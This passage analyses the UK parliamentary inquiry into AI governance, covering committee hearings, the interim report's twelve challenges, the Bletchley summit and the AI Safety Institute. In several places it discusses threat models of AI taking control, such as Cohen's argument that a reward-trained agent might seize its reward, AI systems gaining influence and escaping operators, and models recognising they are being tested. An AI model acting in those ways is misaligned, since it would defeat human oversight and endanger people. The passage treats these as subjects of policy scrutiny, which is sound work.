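Later hearings dealt with particular fields, and the witnesses mostly discussed the risks they met at work. On 8 March Professor Andrew Hopkins, chief executive of the drug-discovery company Exscientia, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that "the risk is actually not applying AI in many cases". He described a trial in which AI recommended existing drugs for patients with advanced blood cancer, after testing more than 100 drugs on samples of their cells. In about a quarter of the patients who received recommended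 drugs, the disease had not progressed after four years. In a control group of about 15, everyone's disease had progressed within about a year. Exscientia was also making around 250 compounds for each new drug project, compared with an industry norm of about 2,500.

The trial was small, but Hopkins's point matters to any argument for caution, because delay can also cause deaths. It does not conflict with Cohen's proposal, which, unlike a general pause on AI, would still allow a program that only predicts which drug will kill a cancer cell.

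Mihaela van der Schaar, professor of machine learning and medicine at the University of Cambridge, said that one danger of aiming for artificial general intelligence was "that we forget about humans". She meant that researchers were neglecting practical problems such as hospital logistics. During the pandemic she and two students had worked with NHS Digital to predict how many beds and ventilators hospitals would need.

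She also made a point relevant to Cohen's argument, though she was not discussing extinction. Some AI excels in what she called a Petri dish, a setting with fixed rules such as the board game Go. A program can play Go billions of times to learn what works, but nobody can reorganise the NHS that many times. This gives some reason to doubt that mastery of games would quickly lead to an agent that could outmanoeuvre people. It is only a limited reason, because an agent can learn about the world from records and text without trying everything itself.

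The hearing on schools took place on 29 March, the day the White Paper appeared. Daisy Christodoulou, head of education at the assessment company No More Marking, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that people in AI had "quite strong disagreements about where it is going". Some expected near-flawless systems within a year or two, while others thought progress would stall because the models had no real understanding. Rose Luckin, a professor at University College London who studies AI in education, worried that existing regulators did not know enough about the technology to do the job the White Paper gave them.

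Tracey Crouch asked Luckin whether she thought humans could remain the highest form of intelligence. "I do, but we have to make the right decisions," Luckin said, adding that the brain was far beyond what AI could do. She also said that companies kept promising a human in the loop, but that a person who did not understand AI would not be much help. Her point is relevant to the February evidence, because Joseph's safeguard needs a person who can recognise a problem and has the power to act on it.

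Metcalfe asked the next two witnesses how risky AI was, meaning the risk to education. Matthew Glanville of the International Baccalaureate called it medium. Joel Kenyon, a science teacher, called it relatively low in his subject, because pupils took exams without access to AI, and higher in subjects with coursework.

On 10 May the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee discussed AI in the creative industries. Kevin Brennan, a guest from the culture committee, asked whether AI was "an existential threat for audio artists", meaning that their work might disappear. Paul Fleming, head of the actors' union Equity, largely agreed about audio work, but said that new technology also created jobs and that his union was not predicting doom. More than 60% of Equity's members, and more than 90% of its audio artists, expected AI to affect their work.

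A week earlier, outside this inquiry, the committee had heard from Sir Patrick Vallance, who had just stepped down as the Government's chief scientific adviser. He too spoke of jobs, and thought AI could affect them as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### The written evidence

Some of the written evidence dealt with extreme risks that did not require AI to escape human control. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, wrote a submission with Richard Moulange (GAI0071) that covered weapons, the escalation of conflict and nuclear deterrence. Deterrence works partly because each side expects the other to be able to retaliate after an attack. If AI could find an enemy's hidden submarines and missile launchers, a government might believe that it could destroy them all at once, and its rival might be tempted to fire first.

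CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, a summary of its submission, argued that the UK was well placed to lead the world in understanding and managing extreme risks. It recommended strong institutions around the regulators to supply expertise and find gaps, and said that reducing extreme risks might need more regulation that anticipated harm and applied across fields. This was nearly the opposite of Shadbolt's advice, and it went further than the Government's plan to leave most of the work to existing regulators. CLTR's position did not depend on anything Cohen had said about reward.

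Haydn Belfield, a researcher at CSER in Cambridge, and several colleagues also sent a paper (GAI0094), as did DeepMind (GAI0100). DeepMind was not on the company panel in February. It had more experience building planning agents than any company that was, so its researchers would have known what Fletcher was asking about.

Other contributors kept to the committee's questions. BCS (2022), the professional body for computing, explained that it had based its evidence on its earlier response to the Government's plans for regulation, because the committee was mainly examining those plans. This is a reason for caution in counting contributors on each side, since an organisation that did not mention extinction may have thought the idea absurd or may simply have answered what the committee asked.

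### Who faced the question

The table covers the twenty witnesses who appeared between January and 10 May.

| Date | Witnesses | Exchanges on extinction or the nearest subject |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Maike Osborne, Michael Cohen | Asked about AI's risks, both said that it could cause human extinction |
| 25 January | Katherine Holden (techUK), Manish Patel (Jiva.ai) | Fletcher mentioned "apocalyptic things", then asked what excited them about AI |
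| 22 February | Hugh Milward | Asked about planning algorithms that might remove humans; did not know what they were |
| 22 February | Jen Gennai | Same question; did not share the concern, because people set the objective and monitor the system |
| 22 February | Adrian Joseph | Same question; recommended risk categories, skilled regulators and human checks |
| 22 February | Wendy Hall, Nigel Shadbolt | No question on extinction; both welcomed the idea of rules built in from the start |
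| 8 March | Andrew Hopkins, Delmiro Fernandez-Reyes, Mihaela van der Schaar | No question on extinction; discussed risks in medicine |
| 29 March | Rose Luckin | No question on extinction; thought humans could remain the most intelligent |
| 29 March | Daisy Christodoulou, Matthew Glanville, Joel Kenyon | No question on extinction; discussed risks in education |
| 10 May | Paul Fleming, Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, Coran Darling, Hayleigh Bosher | Brennan asked Fleming about a threat to audio artists' work |

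The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard from four more witnesses in two panels on 24 May, among them the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence.

At least five of the 24 witnesses were asked about AI wiping out humanity. Two were co-authors who believed in the danger, and the other three worked for large companies with a commercial interest in AI. Only Gennai disagreed directly, in a brief answer. Shadbolt and van der Schaar were independent of those companies and had the expertise to examine Cohen's assumptions, but nobody asked them to. The numbers therefore cannot show what experts in general believed.

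No panel up to 10 May brought together experts who disagreed about extinction. Osborne and Cohen appeared together in January and agreed, and neither was there to respond when the companies later replied.

The committee knew that direct argument between witnesses could be useful. At the schools hearing, Luckin suggested that if AI could pass an exam, there might be something wrong with the exam. "Rose, I would fundamentally disagree with that," said Christodoulou. Clark remarked that the committee liked "spirited witnesses" and let each reply to the other. Within a few minutes the two witnesses had agreed that schools must still teach the basics, even those a machine could handle, and had narrowed their dispute to whether pupils needed final exams. A similar exchange between Cohen and a sceptical researcher might have established which of Cohen's assumptions they disagreed about.

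On 8 November, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, by then renamed, questioned two representatives of the Government about its AI Safety Summit. The committee's interim report, already published, had relied on press quotations for the views of sceptical scientists.

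## The interim report of August 2023

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its interim report on 31 August 2023, two months before the Government's summit on AI safety. The inquiry was still running, but members thought AI was developing too quickly for them to delay their first findings. They opened the report with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, disclosed this in the next paragraph, and remarked that AI was not yet "a perfect substitute for the way things are done now".

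### The twelve challenges

The committee admitted that the best policies were not always obvious. In its central chapter it therefore named twelve problems that any system for governing AI would have to deal with, and told the Government to explain how it would address each:

1. **Bias:** AI can introduce or reinforce prejudice that society finds unacceptable.
2. **Privacy:** AI can identify people and use their personal information in ways the public does not want.
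3. **Misrepresentation:** people can use AI to fake someone's behaviour, opinions or character.
4. **Access to data:** only a few organisations hold the very large datasets that the most powerful AI needs.
5. **Access to compute:** only a few organisations have enough computing power to develop it.
6. **Black box:** some AI systems cannot explain their results.
7. **Open source:** publishing code may help transparency and innovation, while keeping it private may make harm easier to regulate but concentrate market power.
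8. **Intellectual property and copyright:** some AI systems use other people's work, and policy must establish and enforce the owners' rights.
9. **Liability:** policy must settle whether developers or providers are responsible when third parties use AI to do harm.
10. **Employment:** AI will disrupt jobs, and policymakers must anticipate and manage this.
11. **International coordination:** countries need to work together on rules for a global technology.
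12. **Existential:** some people think AI is a major threat to human life, and if that is possible, governance must protect national security.

Greg Clark told reporters that the challenges were "more concrete and more specific" than the five principles in the White Paper, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs say UK at real risk of falling behind on AI regulation*. That is fair for most of them, but not for the twelfth, which begins with what "some people think". In the other eleven, the committee described the problem as a fact or a possibility it accepted.

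### From human life to national security

Under the twelfth heading, the report describes the belief that AI is "a major threat to human life" and concludes that, if this might be true, the country needs "protections for national security".

The condition was easy to meet because ministers had already accepted in the White Paper that AI might pose an existential risk, though they thought it improbable. The committee could therefore reach its conclusion without deciding how likely extinction was.

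The conclusion is harder to justify. National security is mostly about protecting a country from people who mean it harm, such as hostile states and terrorists, through intelligence, secrecy, armed forces and allies. These would help more against a group that used AI to design a pathogen than against loss of control, where the system's developers might mean no harm and might work for a company in a friendly country. The two dangers can also call for opposite policies. A government that fears its enemies' AI will want better AI of its own, whereas Osborne had asked governments to stop racing each other.

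The change of subject had practical advantages. Security agencies already have staff and budgets, and they are used to preparing for events that will probably never happen. They could also help stop someone stealing a dangerous model. MPs who disagreed about extinction could agree on protecting the country. But the new heading also allowed the committee to answer a question about the defence of the UK without answering the original one about the survival of humanity.

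Clark reasoned in the same way on the day of publication. In PoliticsHome's *Government Urged To "Get On With" Regulating AI*, he said that one of the Government's advisers had warned that AI could threaten many lives within two years. He argued that ministers therefore could not leave the matter to the long term, and that the security services in particular had to act now. This is a good argument for treating catastrophic risk as urgent, but it leaves open whether anyone needed to act on the risk of extinction.

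### Paragraphs 82 to 88

The adviser was Matt Clifford. The committee quoted him in paragraph 82 alongside Ian Hogarth, an investor who chaired the Government's new Foundation Model Taskforce, which was to research AI safety. Hogarth had written that "God-like AI" might be beyond human control and could bring about the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race". The committee then said that, according to Clifford, "such a prospect" would soon be realistic.

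Clifford had said that models expected in two years' time could pose threats that would "kill many humans, not all humans", which is a catastrophic risk. Hogarth was writing about an existential risk, and the committee conflated the two. As a result, a careless reader could conclude that a Government adviser expected human extinction to be a realistic danger by 2025, though nobody quoted in these paragraphs had said so.

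The committee spent the next two paragraphs on security. In paragraph 83 it summarised the written evidence of Jess Whittlestone and Richard Moulange on new biological and chemical weapons, accidental escalation and weakened nuclear deterrence. In paragraph 84 it quoted Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser. He did not expect AI to change military doctrine as much as nuclear weapons had, but he thought it was the future of defence and that the UK needed to be "at the forefront". His evidence was about warfare, so it has little bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control.

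Paragraph 85 finally deals with the dispute over extinction. The committee observed that mutually assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers will not attack each other because both would be destroyed, is widely accepted, but that people disagree about whether the existential risks described in May 2023 are realistic. The comparison is odd, because agreement on how to deter a nuclear attack is no guide to the accuracy of a forecast about AI. The committee then reported Osborne's view that "such predictions could come to pass" and her hope that nuclear controls might be a model for controlling AI. She gave that evidence in January, four months before the statement she appears to endorse in the report.

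In paragraph 86 the committee quoted Cohen's image of the deadly button on Mars. Citing an article on the news site Vox, it added that it would be difficult to establish a shared understanding and an inspection system like those for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

The interim report did not explain why an AI system trained by reward might try to seize the reward, which was the reasoning the button illustrated. It also did not say that Cohen's proposed rules covered only long-term planning agents. A reader who had not seen the transcript would know that Cohen feared a catastrophe but not why, and so could not judge whether he was right. This is the most serious weakness of the passage, because his argument rests on stated assumptions that a critic could have challenged one by one.

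Paragraph 87 contains the sceptical case. The committee repeated the White Paper's phrase "high impact but low probability" without asking for the evidence behind it, then quoted two critics. Joelle Pineau, vice-president of AI research at Meta, had warned that a focus on artificial general intelligence prevented rational discussion of other outcomes and "takes the oxygen out of the room". Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, had suggested that "if something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is".

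Pineau's complaint is about attention, and it could be justified whether or not extinction was likely. The interim report is slight evidence against it, since the committee gave extinction and security together only six of its 43 paragraphs on the twelve challenges. That left ample space for bias, privacy and copyright. Heaven's remark is a rule of thumb, and he hedged it with "maybe". Cohen had replied to that kind of doubt in January, when he told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that people used to deny that heavier-than-air flight was possible "while birds were flying around them". Neither critic, at least as quoted, identified a mistake in the argument for extinction risk.

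The committee ended the chapter with a single recommendation, in paragraph 88, that the Government should address each of the twelve challenges at home and through international engagement. It did not say whether the fear of extinction was justified, and none of the report's 22 conclusions and recommendations mentions that fear. Nor did it suggest how to test whether the existential challenge had been addressed, as a regulator can test whether a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with black faces than with white ones.

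### Where the quotations came from

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the source of each statement in its footnotes, so readers can see who had answered MPs' questions and who had not.

| Paragraph | Person or document | Origin | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | Ian Hogarth | *Financial Times*, 13 April 2023 | AI could destroy humanity |
| 82 | Matt Clifford | *The Times*, 5 June 2023 | AI could soon kill many people, but not everyone |
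| 83 | Jess Whittlestone and Richard Moulange | Written evidence to the inquiry | AI could threaten security through weapons and escalation |
| 84 | Lord Sedwill | Lords committee on AI in weapons systems, 8 June 2023 | AI will change military doctrine less than nuclear weapons did |
| 85 | Maike Osborne | Hearing of 25 January 2023 | The danger is realistic |
| 86 | Michael Cohen | Hearing of 25 January 2023 | A shared understanding could prevent a race |
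| 86 | Unnamed observer | Vox, 29 June 2023 | Agreement and inspection would be difficult |
| 87 | The White Paper | Government policy, 29 March 2023 | High impact but low probability |
| 87 | Joelle Pineau | *MIT Technology Review* newsletter, 19 June 2023 | The subject crowds out others |
| 87 | Will Douglas Heaven | *MIT Technology Review* newsletter, 29 May 2023 | It may be bad science fiction |

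Under the twelfth challenge, the committee quoted only two witnesses from the inquiry's hearings, Osborne and Cohen, and both were worried. The other two contributors to the inquiry it cited, Whittlestone and Moulange, were worried about different dangers. The committee took the views of both sceptics it named from newsletters.

Only the worried witnesses had therefore faced objections from Aaron Bell and Stephen Metcalfe. No MP could ask Pineau which of Cohen's assumptions she rejected, or ask Heaven how to tell bad science fiction from an accurate forecast. This was unfair to the sceptics too, because a sentence from a newsletter conveys much less of their case than an hour of evidence would. Heaven made his remark a day before the extinction statement, so he cannot have been replying to it.

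Similar caution applies to Hogarth's words. He published them in April as an investor, and the Government announced his appointment to the taskforce only in June. The committee introduced him by his new title, which made a private opinion look more official than it was.

The committee left some relevant doubts from the hearings out of its discussion of the existential challenge. It quoted Jen Gennai of Google elsewhere in the report, on the ups and downs of AI's history and on her preference for regulation based on principles, but did not use the mild doubt she had expressed about AI getting out of control. Osborne's low estimate of the AI of the day and Mihaela van der Schaar's point about the messiness of the real world appear in the second chapter, some 15 pages before the discussion they would have helped to balance.

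The committee did not explain these choices. It may have passed over Gennai's answer because it was brief and she worked for a company with an interest in the outcome, but Pineau worked for such a company too. The committee also had eight weeks to invite a sceptical scientist between its last hearing, on 24 May, and the meeting that approved the report, on 19 July. Candidates were easy to find. An extract from the June newsletter on the website OODA Loop describes Heaven asking AI experts why people were suddenly discussing existential risk. One of them, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, likened the talk to ghost stories.

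### Did the committee imply a verdict?

The committee came closest to stating its own view in paragraph 16, outside its discussion of the twelfth challenge. It concluded that AI is not magic and does not produce "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". It described AI as "akin to other technologies" because people instruct it and use what it produces. The committee cited no evidence for this.

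Members returned to the subject in paragraph 122, which discusses calls to pause the development of some kinds of AI. The best known was an open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes the letter's question of whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The committee was "unconvinced that such a pause is deliverable". It accepted that nobody could responsibly ignore AI leaders who said new regulation was essential, but noted that firms with an advantage sometimes use regulation to defend it against newer competitors.

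One could reasonably read these passages as a quiet rejection of extinction risk. If AI only ever carries out human instructions, Cohen's agent cannot exist, and human misuse is the only danger in the twelfth challenge. The suspicion about leading firms gives readers a reason to discount the extinction statement, which the heads of several such firms had signed. In its summary, the committee also wrote that people should not view AI as capable of supplanting humans in all areas of society and the economy. The arrangement of paragraphs 85 to 87 supports this reading too, because the worried witnesses come first and Heaven's joke about science fiction comes last.

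However, paragraph 16 is in a chapter about what AI was in 2023. Osborne had said much the same about current systems while thinking that far more capable ones might arrive this century, so a person could accept the paragraph and still worry about the future. Just before paragraph 16, the committee concluded that the speed of progress had surprised "even well-informed observers", which gives little reason for confidence about what AI will never do. The doubt in paragraph 122 was about whether governments could bring about a pause, and someone who thought extinction likely might share it. Members also welcomed the taskforce and Hogarth's appointment to lead it, which they probably would not have done if they thought his warning absurd.

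The wording of paragraph 16 is a poor guide because it mixes sentience, self-improvement and independent decision-making. Cohen's agent has to make its own decisions, but it does not have to be sentient or improve itself. On decision-making, the paragraph conflicts with the first answer the committee heard, when Osborne was asked to define AI and approved of a Government definition based on adaptiveness and autonomy. Later in the same session, Clark asked whether AI's role as an assistant was "just a current and temporary restriction". She agreed that there was "no law that says that AI will always be limited".

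Paragraph 122 does not rebut the Oxford witnesses' evidence either. Cohen had asked for rules on one class of algorithm rather than a pause, and as a doctoral student he had no market position to defend. A danger may be real even when a company has a selfish reason to warn of it, and the committee did not claim otherwise.

The minutes also suggest that the report contains no hidden verdict on extinction. Metcalfe, who had called Cohen's scenario unrealistic, and Katherine Fletcher, who had spoken of "apocalyptic things" to regulate, both attended the meeting on 19 July at which members agreed the text without a vote. Bell, who had asked Cohen and Osborne how realistic extinction was, did not attend. Either Metcalfe or Fletcher would probably have objected to a clear ruling on extinction, whichever way it went.

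The committee's members seem to have doubted the threat from machines that act on their own and taken seriously the threat from people who use machines to kill, though the committee did not state this as a finding. This view would explain why the discussion under a heading about a threat to human life ends with national security, since security agencies are the natural defence if every dangerous machine has a dangerous person behind it. But Cohen had challenged exactly this assumption, and the committee neither defended it nor told its readers that it was disputed.

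### The summit and the AI Bill

In paragraphs 119 and 120, members welcomed the coming summit and asked that the twelve challenges form the basis for its discussions. They wanted the Government to invite as many countries as possible, so that governments could develop a shared understanding of the challenges and opportunities of AI. They also wanted a separate forum where "like-minded countries" with liberal, democratic values would protect one another against states and others hostile to those values.

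Clark explained the division when reporters asked about China. He said in the Guardian's report *Britain must become a leader in AI regulation, say MPs* that it would be useful to have "as many voices there as possible", but that some security questions needed "a more trusted forum". This makes sense for misuse, because a government would be foolish to describe its weaknesses to a rival. It creates a difficulty for loss of control, because Cohen's remedy depended on every potential competitor, including China, understanding that the button kills everyone. A discussion held only among allies could not achieve that, so the choice between the open meeting and the closed one would matter a great deal, but the committee did not say in which of them governments should discuss extinction.

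The interim report also did not recommend a new international body. Osborne's comparison with nuclear weapons might suggest one like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Rishi Sunak had told another group of MPs on 4 July that anything of that kind was a long way off, and the committee quoted him without disagreeing.

Its main domestic demand was for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech that November, which would set out the Government's proposed laws for the last session before the general election. If ministers missed this chance, the committee thought, no new law was likely before late 2025, and by then the European Union's AI Act might have become the standard everyone else had to follow. The Government had already said it might one day require regulators to have "due regard" to the White Paper's principles, and the committee argued that this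 alone justified a short Bill.

A law of that sort would have done little about extinction, because it would have relied on existing regulators, none of which was responsible for the danger Cohen described. The committee came closer to addressing this problem when it said that meeting all twelve challenges might need a stronger central coordinating function, and when it asked for a check on whether any regulators lacked powers. It did not specifically mention the twelfth challenge in either case. Clark wanted any Bill to take account of all twelve, but he also described it as "targeted and minimal".

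### The reception

Most journalists reported the demand for a law and paid little attention to extinction. The BBC's *Pass AI law soon or risk falling behind, MPs warn* named several challenges, including bias, privacy, employment and copyright, but did not mention the existential one. The Guardian put it last in its list. The Independent's *Rishi Sunak warned of ‘12 risks of AI’* listed all twelve, then moved on to China, legislation and medicine.

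PoliticsHome described the twelfth challenge as a threat to human life "in the long-run", but in the same article Clark said that ministers could not put it off to the long term. The confusion is understandable because the committee had given no timescale for extinction, and the only date in the passage was in Clifford's warning about something less severe.

A few publications gave the existential danger more weight than the committee had. The technology site TechRound moved it to the top of the list and reported that MPs wanted AI's threat to humanity to be a focus of any government. But Clark had told the Press Association that no single risk had priority and that they "all have to be addressed together", according to LBC's *Government urged to address AI ‘risks’ to avoid ‘spooking’ public* (2023). He also worried that public alarm could lead to a backlash that stood in the way of AI's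 benefits.

Specialists mostly focused on the parts of the report that concerned their own work. Cozier's *UK Committee calls for international cooperation to address existential challenge of AI* (2023), written for the Society of Chemical Industry, put the twelfth challenge in the headline. The IPKat's *UK Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Report on AI* (2023), by intellectual property lawyers, did nearly the reverse and opened with the passage denying that AI creates sentient machines. The committee's own words supported both emphases. Inside Global Tech's *UK Parliament Publishes Interim Report on the UK's AI Governance Proposals* (2023), written for legal readers, concentrated on the proposed Bill.

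The Government's spokesperson told reporters about the summit and the £100 million for the taskforce, and did not say whether ministers would introduce the Bill.

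## The Bletchley summit and the Government's evidence, September 2023 to February 2024

The White Paper of March 2023 had mentioned extinction only as an example of what a monitoring team should watch for, but by the autumn ministers were preparing an international summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI. The chair of the Lords committee asked Viscount Camrose, a minister, whether the Government now wanted to make the UK a centre for AI safety or to make the most of the opportunities. Camrose replied that there might be "a false dichotomy" between the two, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

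### Two ways of losing control

On 25 October, a week before the summit, the Government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the delegates. The term means general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as the best of the day. An expert panel reviewed the paper, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) stated that the paper did not represent government policy.

The paper describes two forms of loss of control. In the first, people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems whose aims differ from their own. In the second, AI systems act to gain influence and reduce human control. The news site Rappler picked out the paper's present-day examples of the first form, including medical algorithms that had misdiagnosed patients and recommendation algorithms that had led people to consume more extremist content.

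Cohen had warned the committee about the second form. The first does not depend on his assumptions about agents that test where their reward comes from. A country might come to rely on AI so heavily that pulling the plug, as Metcalfe suggested, would be possible but would do more immediate harm than leaving it on, even after people had noticed that something was wrong. However, the examples describe harms far less severe than extinction, and a hospital can stop using a program that makes bad diagnoses.

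The forum post *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”* reproduces passages in which officials wrote that loss of control could be catastrophic only if AI systems obtained some control over important systems, such as military or financial ones. They called this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Many experts thought that people really might lose control, perhaps permanently. Some expected highly capable AI agents soon, while others doubted that anyone would ever build them.

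This was more useful than the White Paper or the interim report because it identified two points of dispute: whether such agents were possible and whether they could obtain enough power to do great damage.

### What the declaration covered

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", in a passage quoted by Out-Law News, a legal news service. They thought the danger might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

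The governments did not mention extinction in the Bletchley Declaration. A commenter on the forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* noticed this but still graded the wording "maybe B+". Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, saw an international consensus that future systems could cause catastrophic harm. That is a fair reading, and the omission probably made the consensus easier to reach, because governments that disagreed about extinction could all sign a warning about catastrophe.

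The declaration improved on the committee's twelfth challenge in one respect, by expressly including unintended harm. China and the United States had therefore both accepted that problems of control could be dangerous. But this fell well short of the shared understanding that Cohen thought could prevent a race, because nobody at Bletchley had agreed that advanced AI would kill everyone.

The Government had also held both kinds of meeting the committee wanted, one open to many countries and one for allies. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who had represented the Prime Minister in the preparations, described the arrangements to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 8 November. China took part fully on the first day. On the second day, ministers from all 28 countries agreed to produce a report on the state of the science, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, while Rishi Sunak and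 a smaller group of "like-minded" countries discussed safety testing with the companies (Q658–662).

China thus joined the discussion of the dangers but not the agreement on testing for them. Clifford said this had always been the plan, because the tests were intrusive and Chinese and western AI companies did not serve each other's markets (Q660). This reasoning makes sense for misuse, since each country can test the products its own public will use. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a system that escaped its operators in one country might not stay there.

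As the summit closed, Greg Clark praised the Government for organising it and accepted that the declaration had correctly identified potential risks. But in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), he said existential risk was "just one of the 12 governance challenges" and that he wanted ministers to deal with "here-and-now issues as a priority". The Committee's notice of its next hearing, *Prime Minister’s representative to AI Summit questioned on UK approach* (2023), went further by contrasting "potentially existential threats" with the twelve challenges. It described the twelve as being about the effects of AI "right now", although the twelfth was existential risk.

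### The AI Safety Institute

Sunak had announced on 26 October that the taskforce under Ian Hogarth would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, as Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, told the Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). In November she presented the institute's founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament. Its foreword called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

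Its jobs were to test advanced models, research safety and share information with other countries. Emran Mian, the department's director general for digital technologies, told MPs that it had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that funding would continue at that level until the end of the decade (Q669).

Until then, companies had mostly tested their own models. Clifford said that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, before releasing it. He called this responsible, but said that companies did not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them, and that OpenAI now had competitors, so it would be under pressure to release its next model early (Q659). Nine companies had therefore agreed to let governments test their next models before release. When Dawn Butler asked how firm the commitments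 were, Clifford said that the companies had made them in good faith but could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow" (Q687).

Clifford explained that testers needed a model in the form the public would get (Q687). The institute was not asking for the model weights, the numbers that make up the raw model. Testing the public version is a sound way to check for misuse, because a terrorist who wants help with a weapon will normally be using that version. It addresses Cohen's concern less well, because a system capable of taking control might do so on its developer's own computers before there was a public version to test.

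Metcalfe asked whether a model might learn from the tests (Q664). Clifford answered that ChatGPT did not learn from one session to the next, and that the companies had agreed not to use the testers' inputs in future models (Q665). This answered Metcalfe's question but did not address the problem of models recognising that they are being tested.

The institute's early work went beyond misuse. Mian said the taskforce had presented findings at each of the summit's round-table discussions, one of which was about how far AI agents could act independently of the people controlling them (Q670). Much of this research had not yet been peer reviewed.

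### Clifford and Mian before the committee

Clark had expected to question Donelan on 8 November. Clifford and Mian came instead, at short notice, two days before Clifford's appointment ended. This gave the committee an unusual chance to question Clifford, the adviser whose warning about the next two years it had quoted in its interim report.

In 103 questions, nobody mentioned Clifford's warning or asked about human extinction. One question might have been enough to correct the interim report, which had confused his warning with Hogarth's. The MPs could also have asked what evidence he had for the two-year figure and whether he still believed it.

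He thought the risk from the models of the day was "relatively low", and said it was an open question whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack from beginning to end (Q663). But he expected companies to release new models in 2024 after spending perhaps 10 to 100 times as much on them as the $60 million that GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost, and he said neither the Government nor the developers could tell in advance what those models would be able to do (Q655). That uncertainty is a good reason to test the models, but a weak reason to expect mass deaths by the middle of 2025.

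The questioning came closest to Cohen's subject at the end, when Metcalfe asked whether AI was getting close to sentience (Q752). Clifford replied that it did not really matter, since the victim of a killer robot would not care whether the robot was sentient. He said people had no idea how to make a machine conscious but did know how to make one intelligent, if intelligence meant "the ability to achieve goals in an uncertain environment". He did not expect human-level AI within the next two years, but said some very intelligent people in the field thought it entirely possible within the decade.

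Clifford's account was better than the one in paragraph 16 of the interim report because it separated intelligence from sentience. His definition also describes Cohen's agent quite well, but nobody followed this up before the hearing ended three questions later.

### Had the summit neglected present harms?

The MPs spent far longer on this question. Clark began by asking what the Government meant by safety, and got Clifford to agree that biased AI was a safety risk (Q655–657). Clifford later said that the institute had shown delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class (Q688). When Butler said that some organisations had felt excluded, Mian replied that reporters had "massively oversold" the division between civil society groups worried about the present and technical organisations worried about extinction (Q673). But Clifford had already acknowledged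 that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and that countries disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety at all (Q666).

Clark was more interested in what the Government had done than in what delegates had discussed, and the witnesses had weaker answers on this. Vice-President Kamala Harris had announced that the American safety institute would give technical guidance to regulators, but Mian said it was too early to know whether the British one would (Q707). Clark pointed out that the UK's standard for disclosing how public bodies used algorithms was voluntary and had produced only six reports (Q709–710). He asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes, and Mian did not know (Q732–734). Clark did not dispute the value of the work on frontier models, but he wanted the Government to address these issues "at the same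 time" (Q730).

Tracey Crouch, whose question in January had prompted Cohen's warning that AI could kill everyone, said she found some witnesses' accounts of its potential harms "quite frightening". She was not confident that anyone would control it properly (Q726). Mian told her about the institute and the regulators' work, but this did not address her concern about how bad the harms might be.

Both sides in this argument overlooked what ministers would do if the institute found a model dangerous and the company released it anyway. This mattered more for the twelfth challenge, but no MP asked about it. Mian had said that existing regulators could handle most harms and that the gap had been "on the safety side", which was why the Government was investing in the institute (Q706), but the institute could only test models.

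### The Government accepts the twelfth challenge

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the Government's formal response to the interim report (HC 248) on 16 November, eleven weeks after the report and nine days after a King's Speech without an AI Bill. Ministers agreed with all twelve challenges, according to *Governance of AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. They cited the summit, the declaration and the institute among the steps they had taken, and said they did not want to rush to legislate. The response also mentioned the central team for monitoring AI risks proposed in the White Paper. Bristows, another law firm, complained in its *AI Governance Update* that much of the response repeated earlier statements.

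Agreeing with the twelfth challenge committed the Government to very little, because ministers could accept the committee's conditional wording without estimating the chance of extinction or saying what protection would be enough. Wiggin described the challenge as AI "in the sphere of national security" threatening human life. He had mistaken the committee's proposed remedy, national security, for the area where the danger arises, which was easy to do because the committee had connected the two so loosely.

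Clark wrote to Donelan about the governance of AI on 10 November, two days after the hearing, and she replied on 24 November. After the hearing, Clark still wanted the department's assessment of whether the Information Commissioner had enough power (Q718–720), so the letters probably dealt more with regulators than with extinction.

### Donelan and Munby

Donelan appeared on 13 December with Sarah Munby, her department's most senior official. The MPs asked 67 questions, mostly about the missing Bill, regulators, computing power and elections, and none about extinction.

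Donelan's main reason for not legislating was that "no country has a full handle on exactly what the risks are", as she told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (Q756). She had given Clark much the same answer in the Commons a month earlier (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). This answer is hard to reconcile with the White Paper, though nobody put this to her. If ministers did not yet understand the risks, they had little basis for calling the probability of an existential one low.

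She also argued that a law would take about a year to pass, and the next models would arrive within six months. But more models would follow those, and she accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually. When Clark asked how a single-clause Bill could stifle innovation, she said that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on only one aspect of AI (Q758–760).

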